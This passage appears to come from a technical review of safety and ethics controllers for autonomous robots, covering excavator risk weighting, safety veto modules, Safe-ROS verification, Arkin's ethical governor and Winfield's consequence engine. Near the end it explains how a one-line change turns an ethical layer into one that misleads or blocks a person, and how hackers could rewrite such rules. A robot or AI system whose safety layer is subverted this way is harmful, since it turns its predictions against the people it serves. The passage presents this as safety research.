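Here is how the tree might work with made-up numbers. For one possible action, the robot predicts a 1 per cent chance that the tilt will exceed the main limit, and a 10 per cent chance that it will fall between the smaller limit and the main one. The robot also predicts a 5 per cent chance of a sudden rotation, a 60 per cent chance of rugged ground, and a 50 per cent chance that it will be going fast enough to rock on that ground. If these causes are independent, the probability of rocking from driving is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and from either driving or sudden rotation it is 1 − (0.95 × 0.7) = 0.335. The probability of toppling is then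 0.01 + (0.10 × 0.335), or about 4.4 per cent. If the robot slows down enough to prevent rocking from driving, only a sudden rotation can rock it, and the probability of toppling falls to 0.01 + (0.10 × 0.05), or 1.5 per cent.

The controller multiplies the probability of each hazard by its severity and adds the results:

V_safe(a) = Σ Pr(h) · Sev(h)

Severity is negative here, so a score closer to zero means a safer action. If toppling has a severity of −10 and there are no other hazards, the fast action scores about −0.44 and the slow one −0.15. The score is risk as usually defined, with a minus sign. The probabilities already include the uncertainty about the ground, so the planner does not need a separate confidence level.

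### Combining safety with progress

The controller then combines the safety value with a task value:

V_tot(a) = W_s · V_safe(a) + (1 − W_s) · V_task(a)

The weight W_s ranges from 0, where the controller ignores safety, to 1, where it ignores the task. For driving, the task value measures how far an action moves the excavator towards its target.

Seward and colleagues illustrate the safety part with a choice between two actions. The excavator is 95 per cent certain that it is driving at medium speed over rough ground. It can make a gentle turn or go straight ahead:

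| Action | Possible result | Probability | Safety reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle turn | Smooth ground | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Gentle turn | Rough ground | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Straight ahead | Very rough ground, at slow speed | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Straight ahead | Rough ground near a person, at slow speed | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The rewards in this example are positive, unlike the penalties in the formula, but a higher number still means a safer result. If the excavator's estimate of its present state is correct, the turn has a safety value of (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.66. Going straight has a value of (0.9 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.29. A full calculation would repeat this for the other possible present states, which have a combined probability of 5 per cent, and weight the result for each state by the probability of that state.

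On safety alone, the excavator should turn. The paper gives no task values for the two actions, so suppose for illustration that the turn scores 0.4 for progress and going straight scores 0.9. The totals are then:

- Gentle turn: 0.66 W_s + 0.4 (1 − W_s) = 0.4 + 0.26 W_s
- Straight ahead: 0.29 W_s + 0.9 (1 − W_s) = 0.9 − 0.61 W_s

The totals are equal when 0.87 W_s = 0.5, so W_s is about 0.57. With equal weights of 0.5, going straight scores higher, by 0.595 to 0.53. When W_s is 0.75, the turn scores higher, by 0.595 to 0.44. The operator's setting alone changes the decision, since the site is the same in both cases.

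The example also shows how much the decision depends on the rewards people choose. Being near a person scores 0.2, only slightly worse than the 0.3 for very rough ground. If going straight were certain, rather than 10 per cent likely, to bring the excavator near a person, its safety value would fall only from 0.29 to 0.20. With equal weights, going straight would still score higher, by 0.55 to 0.53. These numbers only illustrate the method, but a real controller would also act on badly chosen rewards.

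### The trench test

Seward and colleagues tested the method in a simulator with sloping ground, hazards and a virtual excavator that had its own sensors. They placed a trench across the excavator's planned path, so it could topple if it kept going. The task value rewarded only progress towards the target, so avoiding the trench depended entirely on the safety value.

The controller made a decision every 2.5 seconds and assessed safety two steps ahead. The researchers varied the safety weight and the uncertainty in the excavator's map. In one set of runs, the map showed a trench whose position was uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.25 or 0.5 metres. The excavator turned away earlier when the position was less certain and when the safety weight rose from 0.5 to 0.75.

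In another set of runs, the tilt of the ground was uncertain, with a standard deviation of up to 8 degrees. At a weight of 0.1, the safety value had too little influence for the excavator to avoid the trench, and it toppled. Higher weights reduced both the average and the maximum risk that the controller estimated during a run. For any given weight, the maximum stayed fairly constant as the map became less certain, because the excavator behaved more cautiously. An operator would therefore not need to choose a new weight for every map. However, these risk figures were the controller's own estimates, so their accuracy depended on its model of the ground.

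The excavator could also stop and scan the ground without moving, which made its estimate of the tilt more certain. With a standard deviation of 8 degrees, it used this option more often as the safety weight increased:

| Safety weight | Total steps | Steps spent only on observation | Remaining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| 0.50 | 22 | 1 | 21 |
| 0.75 | 31 | 9 | 22 |
| 0.90 | 49 | 23 | 26 |

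At 2.5 seconds per step, the run took about 53 seconds at the lowest weight, 0.25, and just over two minutes at the highest, 0.9. Of the 28 extra steps, 23 were observations. At 0.9, the excavator stopped to look after almost every movement.

Observation is worth the time because uncertainty about the ground can make even a gentle slope seem dangerous. Suppose the map shows a slope of 10 degrees, the excavator topples at 25 degrees, and errors in the map are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 degrees. There is then about a 3 per cent chance that the real slope is steep enough to topple the excavator. If a scan confirms the slope and reduces the standard deviation to 3 degrees, the probability falls below one in a million, and the controller can safely give the action a much better score.

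The planner can therefore respond to a poor safety score by collecting better evidence or choosing a different action. This still isn't negotiation, because nothing the planner reports can change the severity of toppling or the weight given to safety.

### What the operator's weight can buy

In the simulation, the weight changed the excavator's behaviour in the intended direction, but the results do not establish how often the excavator would topple on a real site. Seward and colleagues described their results as limited. They had not yet built and tested a complete RCS system that made decisions this way, and they reported step counts, paths and estimated risks rather than an accident rate over many runs.

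The short look-ahead of two steps, or five seconds, also affected the results. At the track speeds in the two-action example, 0.2 to 0.4 metres per second, an excavator would travel between one and two metres in that time. The researchers acknowledged that it could therefore steer towards the trench before its calculation included the danger. Near the target, the excavator turned to line up with the slope because it was more stable lengthwise, but the look-ahead did not cover the turn it would soon have to make to reach the target. Looking further ahead would help, but the processing time rises steeply with each extra step.

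RCS may offer a way around this, since its higher levels plan over longer periods. Seward and colleagues proposed using a POMDP at several levels, an approach they called "defence in depth". An upper level could choose a safe route and a lower one safe movements along it. This would provide several chances to catch a danger, unless every level relied on the same faulty map.

The weighted sum also requires safety and task values to be on comparable scales. In the two-action example, doubling both task values to 0.8 and 1.8 would move the switching point from 0.57 to 0.73. An operator who had set the weight at 0.6 to make the excavator turn would see it go straight instead, although the weight and the danger had not changed. Adding a constant to every task value would not move the switching point, because only the gap between the actions counts. The building-site robot example avoided this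 problem by expressing both travel and falls in euros. Seward and colleagues had a measure of risk from their fault trees, but acknowledged they still needed a similar measure for task effectiveness.

Even with well-chosen scales, progress can outweigh danger, as in Albus's weighted sum. Here W_s sets the exchange rate. The controller prefers the riskier of two actions whenever

loss in safety value < gain in task value × (1 − W_s) / W_s

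With a safety weight of 0.5, one unit of progress can offset the loss of one unit of safety. At 0.75 it can offset a third of a unit, and at 0.1 it can offset nine units. Raising the weight increases the progress needed to offset a given loss of safety, but only a weight of 1 rules out the trade, and progress then has no effect on the controller's choices.

The risk from these trades can add up over a journey. Suppose toppling has a severity of −10, the weight is 0.75, and a risky action has a task value 0.3 higher than a risk-free one. The controller would accept almost a 1 per cent chance of toppling for that gain. If it made the same choice 20 times, the chance of toppling at least once would be about 18 per cent. The formula compares the actions available at each step but does not track the total risk, which a risk budget for the whole journey would do.

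Seward and colleagues presented the adjustable weight as an advantage because priorities differ between jobs. They suggested that safety and cost might matter most for a commercial robot, while completing the task and protecting the robot might matter more for a military robot on a battlefield. But on a building site, an operator might lower the weight to finish sooner and put other people near the excavator at greater risk. The 1996 standard of no more accidents than a human-driven machine gave those people a fixed level of protection. The 2007 formula has no equivalent, so someone would have to test which weights, if any, met that standard.

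### Voos's alternative: a limit on risk

In *Online Risk Assessment for Safe Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Voos and Ertle also fed a risk assessment into the planner, but used it as a limit. Their system, designed for service robots that work close to people, rates two kinds of risk from 0 to 1. Physical risk comes from the robot's movements, such as a collision with a person. Deliberative risk comes from its decisions, such as bringing someone the wrong medicine. The planner predicts the situations that a plan would lead to, and can search for a plan in which the risk of every intermediate situation stays below the limit. Under this rule, the planner would reject a plan that exceeded the limit at any point, even if it were faster.

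Physical risk mainly affects a lower layer, which controls the robot's movements. When this risk is high, the layer reduces the maximum speed and may impose a minimum distance from people. It then searches for the best movement within those limits.

Voos and Ertle considered it too difficult to calculate exact probabilities for every accident, so they used fuzzy logic, which turns measurements into overlapping categories such as "small" and "large" and applies if-then rules to them. One rule sets the deliberative risk to large if the robot's goal is to deliver a drug. Another reduces it to small if the robot is highly confident that it is holding the correct yellow box.

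The rules use confidence in different ways. Low confidence in the box leaves the risk high, which is cautious. But the example collision rule assigns a large physical risk when the distance is small and the robot is highly confident that the object is a person. If the robot is unsure that the object is a person, that rule has less effect, and the estimated risk could be too low unless another rule covers the case. A POMDP would keep the possible person in the calculation, with a probability attached.

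In an early test, a wheeled robot with an arm approached a person. As the distance shrank, its estimated physical risk rose and it slowed down. After seven seconds it received the goal of delivering medicine in the yellow box. At first it had low confidence in the box's colour. The lighting improved after it had picked the box up, and the estimated deliberative risk fell. In a separate simulation, a robot followed a path while keeping at least 0.4 metres from another moving robot. These trials show that the assessments could run during operation and influence movement. They do not compare the threshold with a weighted sum, or establish how a risk of 0.3, for example, would relate to actual accidents.

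*Development of Safe Autonomous Mobile Service Robots using an Active Integrated Approach* (Ertle, Voos and Söffker, 2010) later defined the risk value as severity multiplied by probability. Engineers could supply general principles, such as the danger of putting plastic near a heat source, and estimate how the risk changed with distance. For example, if plastic melts on a hot stove but is safe 50 centimetres away, the system could assume that the risk falls linearly between those points.

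They also added a small safety board outside the planner, with its own batteries and a connection that could cut power to the drive motors. The main computer had to send the board a regular heartbeat signal, which slowed if the collision-avoidance software was responding too slowly. If the signal stopped, or if the board's own sensors detected that the robot was starting to fall, the board switched off the motors without input from the planner.

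## Independent safety systems with a veto: a personal robot and a nuclear inspection robot

The safety board that Ertle, Voos and Söffker added to their robot could only cut the power. A more selective safety module can block one movement and leave the others free. Woodman, Winfield and colleagues proposed such a design in *Safety control architecture for personal robots* (2010), for robots that work with people at home and in industry. They placed the safety modules at the top of the control system, above the task modules.

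The deliberative task modules plan and order the steps of a job, while the behavioural safety modules react directly to sensor readings and run constantly alongside any task. In Brooks's subsumption architecture, a higher task layer could switch off the collision reflex below it. Woodman and colleagues reversed this order, so that safety modules can suppress a task module's command but task modules cannot alter safety modules. Such a change would invalidate any earlier proof that the safety module worked.

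### How hazards become rules

In *Building Safer Robots* (Woodman, Winfield and colleagues, 2012), the safety modules became the Safety Protection System, a set of rules that engineers derive from a hazard analysis. The engineers break the robot's job into simple steps. For each step, they use a set of key words to look for ways the software could fail, and a checklist to look for hazards outside the task. Woodman and colleagues drew up the checklist by considering how a robot would work in a factory, a restaurant and a home. Its hazards include gravel that makes the wheels slip and children who climb on the robot.

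The engineers then rate the risk of each hazard. If a risk is too high, they write a safety requirement to reduce it. When software can meet the requirement, they turn it into one or more safety policies, which are if-then rules that sit between the controller and the motors. One policy lets a robot move near a person only if the person is at least 100 millimetres away, the robot has room to stop, and confidence in the readings is at least 0.75.

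For a robot that sorts parts, this process produced 22 policies:

| Response | Policies | Examples of triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | 3 | Fire, crash |
| Stop all movement | 5 | Sudden drop, spoken "stop", unexpected change in weight |
| Stop some movements | 9 | Imminent obstruction, wet floor, excessive gripper pressure |
| Slow down | 5 | Person detected, obstruction nearby |

Seven of these policies came from the checklist, including those for sudden drops and wet floors.

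The risk of a hazard determines how much confidence its policy requires:

confidence needed to allow a movement = s × max(r_h, r_m, r_f)

confidence needed to restrict it = 1 − s × max(r_h, r_m, r_f)

Here s is a weight for severity, and the three r values are weights for the risk to humans, movable objects and fixed objects. For a robot carrying an object near a person, Woodman and colleagues set the largest r at 0.5 and s at 1.5, which gives thresholds of 0.75 and 0.25. The robot therefore slows down even if it is only 25 per cent confident that a person is there. Voos and Ertle's example collision rule instead had less effect when the robot was unsure.

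The method for calculating confidence is less convincing. The software takes n = 2r/q readings, where r is now the confidence that the policy requires and q is a fixed rating of how reliable one reading is. It then computes

c = 2r − σ/n

where σ is the standard deviation of the readings. This is not a probability, since c can reach 1.4 when r is 0.7. The result is high enough for the policy whenever σ is no more than r × n. Suppose q is 0.35 for a sensor that measures distance in millimetres. A policy that requires 0.7 takes four readings and tolerates a standard deviation of up to 2.8 millimetres. A policy that requires 0.875 takes five readings but tolerates up to 4.4 millimetres, so the stricter policy accepts noisier data.

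### One set of rules for design and operation

During development, engineers test the controller with the policies in place, look for unsafe actions and unexpected events, and revise the system before full-scale trials. Because all the policies have the same format, engineers can check that none in the specification is missing. A software tool compares policies in pairs to find conflicts. A diagram of the connections can reveal weak points. In one example, five of six policies depend on a single sensor, so the robot would halt if that sensor failed.

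The same policies then govern the finished robot. If one policy calls for slowing down and another for stopping, the robot stops. The system treats forward and reverse as separate movements, so it can prevent the robot from driving towards a danger but still let it back away.

When a policy blocks a movement completely, the current controller stops and a selection module chooses another one based on the list of policies restricting the robot. If the list includes an obstruction, the module selects a controller that drives around it. If the list includes a nearby person, it selects one that interacts with the person. The task part therefore receives a reason for the veto and can change its plan. Nothing it sends back can change a policy, so the two parts still do not negotiate.

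Each policy also returns a safety rating, which the task part could use to judge how serious a restriction is. Woodman and colleagues' selection algorithm uses only the list of restrictions.

### Testing the personal robot with faults

Woodman and colleagues tested the system on a simulated PeopleBot, a wheeled robot with a gripper. It had to collect parts, inspect them and carry them 3 metres to one of two conveyors, one for good parts and one for bad. After 72 seconds, while the robot was at a table, the researchers injected a faulty command to drive forward. The "at table" policy blocked the command and prevented a collision. The researchers acknowledged that they expected this result, because the policy always activates when the robot detects a table in front of it. The test shows that the veto works when a suitable policy exists, but not that the 22 policies cover every serious hazard.

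In another test, they injected two false readings from an ultrasonic distance sensor, then simulated complete sensor failure. Confidence fell below the required 0.7 in both cases, which triggered the policy. However, the two-line rule printed in the paper stops the robot only if an obstacle is closer than 200 millimetres *and* confidence is at least 0.7. Taken literally, it would let the robot keep driving after the sensor failed. The text describes the intended rule, which stops the robot if the distance *or* the confidence is too low.

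The researchers also measured the delay between a person stepping in front of the robot and the system restricting its movement. It averaged 218 milliseconds over 20 trials. The robot's top speed was only 0.15 metres per second, so it would travel about 3 centimetres in that time. A robot moving at 2 metres per second would travel 44 centimetres before it began to brake.

These tests do not include a comparison with the safety system switched off. The task part relies on the list of restrictions to choose its actions, so it could not work without the safety system. The two parts also share sensors, so if a speed sensor reads too low, the controller may accelerate while the safety policy fails to detect the excess speed. Woodman's 2013 thesis, *Novel approaches for the safety of human-robot interaction*, reported further experiments that included physical hardware, and concluded that the system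 could work safely while remaining available for its tasks most of the time.

### Safe-ROS: a small agent that can stop the robot

Operators of nuclear sites need strong evidence that a robot is safe before they can use it. Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, found that existing methods of hazard analysis still apply to autonomous robots, but they also found a gap where the autonomous software itself must perform a safety function.

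In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) approached this problem by giving the safety function to a program small enough to verify formally, or prove mathematically that it meets a specification. Their architecture is for robots that run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for connecting robot software. An autonomous system does the routine work using standard ROS packages, whose methods for estimating position and planning paths can occasionally produce unsafe movements. A separate safety system can override the autonomous system.

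The prototype is a four-wheeled inspection robot with one safety requirement: it must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. The requirement takes effect in three steps:

1. A Java program reads the distances from the robot's laser scanner. If the shortest is below 5 centimetres, the program adds the fact "too close" to the memory of a software agent.
2. The agent chooses actions using explicit rules and stored facts, which programmers call its beliefs. It has a single plan: if "too close" appears, send a stop signal and record "stopped".
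3. An override node between the planner and the wheels normally forwards the planner's commands unchanged. After a stop signal, it replaces them all with zero velocity.

### What the proofs cover

Benjumea and colleagues used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, to verify this property of the agent:

G(too_close → F stopped)

G means "always" and F means "eventually", so the formula means that whenever the agent believes the robot is too close to an obstacle, it will eventually believe the robot has stopped. This is weaker than the original requirement, which calls for an immediate stop, because the model checker could not handle explicit time limits. The property also concerns the agent's beliefs instead of the robot's motion. Since the agent records "stopped" as soon as it sends the signal, the property can hold while the wheels are still turning. Benjumea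 and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not account for sensor errors, message delays or motor problems.

The researchers verified the override separately, modelling it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool. They proved that the model outputs zero velocity when it has received a stop request, and otherwise forwards commands unchanged. The robot runs a Python version, so the proof applies to the robot only if the two versions behave the same way. The versions may differ in how they end a stop. The Python node is supposed to resume when stop signals cease, but the Dafny model resumes only when it receives a message cancelling the stop.

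Timing matters because a robot has only 5 centimetres in which to stop. With the 0.3-second delay and the braking rate from the building-site example, it would have to travel at less than about 0.15 metres per second.

The safety system is also less independent than intended. In the prototype, it shares a laser scanner and a computer with the autonomous system, so one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues recommend separate processors and sensors for a final version. Speakers at ROSCon FR (2026), a conference for ROS developers, set a stricter boundary, under which ROS 2, the current generation of the software, may request a safe stop and adapt to it, but a certified channel outside ROS must carry it out.

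Even a perfect safety agent would not guarantee that the whole robot was safe. *A compositional approach to verifying modular robotic systems* (2026) describes one way to extend verification to the full system. Engineers write a contract specifying each ROS module's behaviour, then use logical rules to derive properties of the whole system from these contracts. A tool also turns the contracts into monitors that check the modules while the robot is running. The main example is another nuclear inspection robot.

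### Trials, and what happens after a stop

Benjumea and colleagues first tested Safe-ROS in a simulated nuclear waste store, where the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The agent stopped the robot so often that they had to adjust the planner's settings to keep its paths away from unsafe areas, and some stops still occurred afterwards. In a laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit. They do not report the number of trials or how far the robot travelled before stopping, so we cannot calculate a failure rate from the results.

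Safe-ROS does not send the planner the reason for a stop. In the simulation, the researchers provided this feedback themselves by changing the planner's settings. The override also blocks every movement, including reversing, so a robot that stops beside a wall may be unable to back away. Woodman and colleagues' system could block forward movement alone. If the obstacle moves away, the Safe-ROS robot resumes automatically.

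Letting a robot resume automatically is not always acceptable. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a system in which the robot stays stopped until an operator clears the cause of the stop and confirms that the robot can restart. The robot must stand in a stable position while it waits. *Physical AI* adds that a robot needs fresh observations before it reuses its old plan, since its surroundings may have changed.

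A safety module can also send the robot somewhere safer. In *Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026), a supervisor brakes the robot near a safety limit, then replaces its goal with a predefined inspection site. Benjumea and colleagues propose a similar extension to Safe-ROS, in which the safety system would use its own stored waypoints to guide the robot back to a door. This would make better use of a software agent, since they note that a simple hardware cut-off could enforce the present 5-centimetre rule.

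### What a yes-or-no check misses

Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, analysed a warehouse robot that travels at up to 2 metres per second among people. Its original safety logic can only let it continue normally or trigger an emergency stop. Negri, who works at Amazon Robotics, used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding unsafe commands that can occur even when every component works as designed.

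One problem is that the robot can pass close to a person at full speed. Suppose it takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. At full speed it needs 1.2 metres to stop, so engineers might set the emergency stop to trigger at that distance. A person 1.3 metres away would not trigger it, but if they stepped 30 centimetres closer, the robot could no longer stop in time. Negri's requirements limit the robot to 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person, and to 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre. At 1 metre per second, the robot in this example could stop in 35 centimetres.

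The speed limits also help when the robot restarts. In one of Negri's scenarios, the perception software's confidence recovers and the robot starts moving while a person is still 0.8 metres away. A yes-or-no check can only stop the robot or allow full speed, but a graded limit would keep it at or below 0.5 metres per second.

The risk depends on more than distance, because the robot's perception can become less reliable without any obvious failure. In one of Negri's examples, a change in warehouse lighting reduces the perception software's accuracy from 98.2 to 91.7 per cent over three months. In another, the fleet grows from the 20 robots it was designed for to 50, and processing delays rise from 22 to 180 milliseconds. A robot at full speed then travels about 36 centimetres before reacting, up from about 4. The original safety logic does not monitor these changes, so it could still report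 that the way is clear.

Negri proposes a supervisor that tracks unfamiliar inputs, sensor health and delays, and predicts risks a short way ahead. It can change the robot's operating mode, limit its speed or stop it. If perception deteriorates, the supervisor must reduce the speed to 0.5 metres per second within two seconds. A robot could travel almost 4 metres in that time, so it would still need a fast emergency stop to protect people nearby. The design was still in development in March 2026, and neither the 30-day pilot of ten robots nor the longer trial of 120 had started.

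A simpler graded system has worked in a factory. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot cell with an inner stop zone and an outer slow-down zone, like those of Gat's robot Alfred. When something enters only the outer zone, the robot slows to 70 per cent of normal speed, which roughly halves its braking distance at a constant braking rate. The safety monitor intervened repeatedly as workers came to load and unload materials, but it was a research prototype without safety certification.

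Graded responses can also be simple enough to verify formally. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) modelled a nuclear inspection robot that drives at full speed in low radiation, slows down above one threshold and halts above a higher one. Their model of the safety controller had only 209 states, so a model checker could examine them all. They verified that the controller never deadlocks, but did not test it on a physical robot. After halting, the robot waits in place for retrieval, which could leave it exposed to the radiation that triggered the stop.

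## Ethical governors and consequence engines

The safety rules in the inspection robots deal with distance, speed and radiation. Whether an action is acceptable can also depend on who would get hurt and whether the robot could prevent the harm. Since 2009, several researchers have proposed a separate module for such judgements. Albus's value judgment module scored plans and left the decision to the planner. The later modules forbid actions, score them, or do both.

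### Arkin's ethical governor

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) traces the first implementation to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, which built an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons in 2009. The group took the name from the mechanical governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The module sits between the robot's controller and its actuators, and any command to use lethal force must pass through it.

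The governor uses a set of constraints, each either a prohibition or an obligation. Each constraint has a logical condition, a written explanation for people, and a flag that switches it on or off. Prohibitions from the laws of war apply to every mission, and changing them requires two-key permission. Rules of engagement, which can forbid or require an attack, apply to a single mission.

When the controller proposes to attack an identified target, the governor takes four steps:

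1. It turns sensor data and mission information into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It compares these statements with the active prohibitions. If the condition of even one prohibition is true, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks the obligations. At least one must require the attack, because the absence of a prohibition is not enough.
4. It looks for a way to carry out the attack with an acceptable level of collateral damage. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

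In the fourth step, the governor searches for a weapon and a release position. It starts with the most effective weapon and considers each position from which the aircraft could release it. It discards positions that would violate a prohibition, estimates the casualties and damage to buildings for the rest, and keeps the position with the lowest total. It then compares this harm with the military importance of the target, which is rated from 1 to 5. At level 1 it accepts no collateral damage, at level 2 a low amount, at levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and at level 5 even a high amount. If the harm is too great, it repeats the search with less effective weapons until the harm is acceptable or no weapons are left.

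When the governor refuses an attack, it substitutes a non-lethal action, which in the prototype meant continuing the mission. It also reports to the planner which constraints the attack did not satisfy, so that the planner or a human commander can choose another action. The planner cannot change the constraints, but a human operator can override one. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that military lawyers would then receive a message for later review, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. He did not know whether the US Defense Department intended to use the design.

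Arkin's group demonstrated the governor on a simulated aircraft whose controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor. In one scenario, the governor blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a weapon release position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because the target had an importance of 2 and the expected harm counted as low. The weapon data and the scale were hypothetical, and according to *Machine Ethics*, an overview of the field, the proposal was not tested on real robots.

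The governor first rules out any attack that violates a prohibition, then scores the rest. No military gain can outweigh the prohibition on damaging a hospital, because the prohibition is not part of the score. Among the remaining attacks, a target's importance can still offset harm, as in Albus's weighted sum, so whoever rates a target as 5 instead of 2 also decides how many bystander casualties the governor will permit.

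Missing information affects the two kinds of constraint in opposite ways. If the cemetery is not on the map, the statement "near a cultural landmark" never appears, and the governor finds no violation. If evidence for an obligation is missing, the governor blocks the attack. Arkin's group acknowledged that the design assumes targets are identified accurately. They wanted the perception software to attach a certainty to each identification, and the governor to rule out targets below a set threshold. This guards against doubtful identifications but does not protect a hospital that is missing from the records.

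Arkin's group later adapted the design to monitor conversations between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver. When intervention is needed, the new governor uses rules to choose a remark or a gesture, so it starts an action, which a simple veto cannot do.

### Winfield's consequence engine

Rules about a robot's own movements don't cover harm it allows by standing still, such as when someone walks into a hole. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, designed a module that could detect this kind of harm by simulating it. Their consequence engine runs alongside the normal controller. For each action the robot could take next, it simulates the robot, its surroundings and anyone moving nearby. It then rates the predicted danger to the robot and to the person separately, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal.

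In their example, a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has four options:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

If the person's danger is the same for every action, the engine recommends whatever is safe for the robot. Otherwise it recommends the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it sends the robot ahead and to the right, to collide with the person at low speed before they reach the hole.

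Under this rule, the robot's safety never outweighs the person's, which makes the rule stricter than a weighted sum. Suppose one action would destroy the robot and leave the person's danger at 8, while another would keep the robot safe and leave the person's danger at 9. The rule selects the first action. Adding the two danger scores with equal weights gives totals of 18 and 9, which favors the second.

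Robohub's *Ethical robots* describes an earlier version, outlined by Winfield, in which the module vetoes unsafe actions and the controller chooses freely among the rest. The 2014 engine instead scores actions, as Albus's module does, and passes the weighted actions to the controller. The difference matters in the hole scenario, where a module that vetoed every unsafe action would also block the collision that saves the person.

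### Robots at the edge of a hole

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was virtual and measured 60 centimetres on each side. Robot A had the consequence engine. Robot H, which stood in for the person, could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole.

An overhead tracking system supplied the positions, and a laptop ran the simulator at about 600 times real time. The engine began a new cycle every half second, so it could simulate about 300 seconds per cycle, enough to test 30 actions for 10 seconds each.

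There were too many options for the researchers to score each one by hand, so they used a formula. It attracted robot A towards its goal and, only when the simulation showed another robot in danger, attracted A more strongly towards that robot. The engine added the two attractions for each of 30 points on a grid, and penalised any point that would take A into the hole. Rescue usually outweighed progress in this sum because the researchers had given it the stronger pull.

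On its own, A went round the hole every time. When H was heading for the hole, A left its path and drove close enough to trigger H's obstacle avoidance, which turned H away. A then continued to its goal. A saved H in every run, but Winfield and colleagues do not give the number of runs, so we cannot tell how reliable the rescue is.

They then added a second endangered robot, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. In 33 runs, A saved only one robot in about 16, both in 3, and neither in 14.

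Many of the failures came from what Winfield (2014) called "dithering" in *On internal models, part 2*. The engine had no reason to prefer H or H2 and kept no memory of its decision half a second earlier, so robot A tried to reach both and ran out of time to reach either. The successes were largely luck. The robots never started at exactly the same positions or the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to either H or H2 first, and A set off towards that robot. If A still had time after that rescue, it saved the other.

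Winfield and colleagues chose not to include a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought ethics, not engineering, should settle it. This is a good reason not to rank H above H2, but it doesn't explain why they left out a random tie-break. If A had picked one robot at random and kept to its choice, it would have favoured neither and probably saved more of them.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a formal check confirming that a model of the consequence engine selects actions that keep people from harm when possible. The priorities, first over individuals and then over outcomes, have to come from outside the engine. The language for expressing them is too simple for many home robots, which may have to weigh a person's privacy against a duty to report something.

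*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) put a consequence engine inside a governor for robot arms. The governor represents ethical considerations as a risk field that changes with the situation, while still enforcing formal safety constraints. Much like Arkin's governor, it scores ordinary choices and prohibits actions that would violate the constraints.

### One changed line

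Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) developed the engine into an "Ethical Layer" that engineers can add to an existing robot controller. The layer generates possible actions, predicts their results and evaluates them. It can then prevent an action or force the robot to carry one out.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed that a small change can turn this layer against the person it is supposed to help. They used two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, and again one stood in for a human. The "human" had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The assistant robot knew, and it could walk to either button, point to either one, or do nothing.

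About once a second, the assistant worked out which button the human was approaching and predicted where both of them would end up after each of its five possible actions. It assumed that the human would follow if it pointed. It then rated each final position with the formula

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the distance from the wrong button. The rating is about 0.08 at the wrong button and above 0.99 a metre away from it. The assistant carried out the action with the highest rating, provided that the gap between the best and worst actions was more than 0.2.

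The researchers then changed the one line of code that combined the ratings for the human (q_h) and the robot (q_r):

| Version | Value of an action | If the human heads for the correct button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | Does nothing | Points to the correct button |
| Competitive | q_r | Goes to the correct button and blocks the human | Goes to the correct button |
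| Aggressive | −q_h | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

All three use the same prediction software. To help someone, the robot must predict what would harm them and how they will react, and these predictions are equally useful for harming them.

The result applies to any module that both scores and selects actions, and much less to one that can only block them. If someone reversed the logic of the Safe-ROS agent, the nuclear inspection robot would stop and drive at the wrong times, but the agent could not steer it towards anyone. A tampered Ethical Layer could steer its robot towards people, and engineers cannot remove that ability without also preventing the layer from rescuing them.

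### Protecting the module

Vanderelst and Winfield considered three ways the layer could go wrong. A manufacturer could add subtle unethical behaviour to exploit its customers, which no technical measure would prevent, although standards and the fear of exposure might. A user or support engineer could choose bad settings, which manufacturers could prevent by making the settings impossible to adjust. Most seriously, hackers could change the rules in a whole fleet of driverless cars.

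Measures that help regulators could also help an attacker. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) recommends writing a robot's ethical rules in a standard, readable format, perhaps based on the markup language XML, so that regulators can inspect them. It also proposes an "ethical black box" that records the governor's internal states for accident investigators. Vanderelst and Winfield used an XML-like script as their example of rules that users could tamper with. To satisfy both concerns, the rules would have to be readable but protected from editing.

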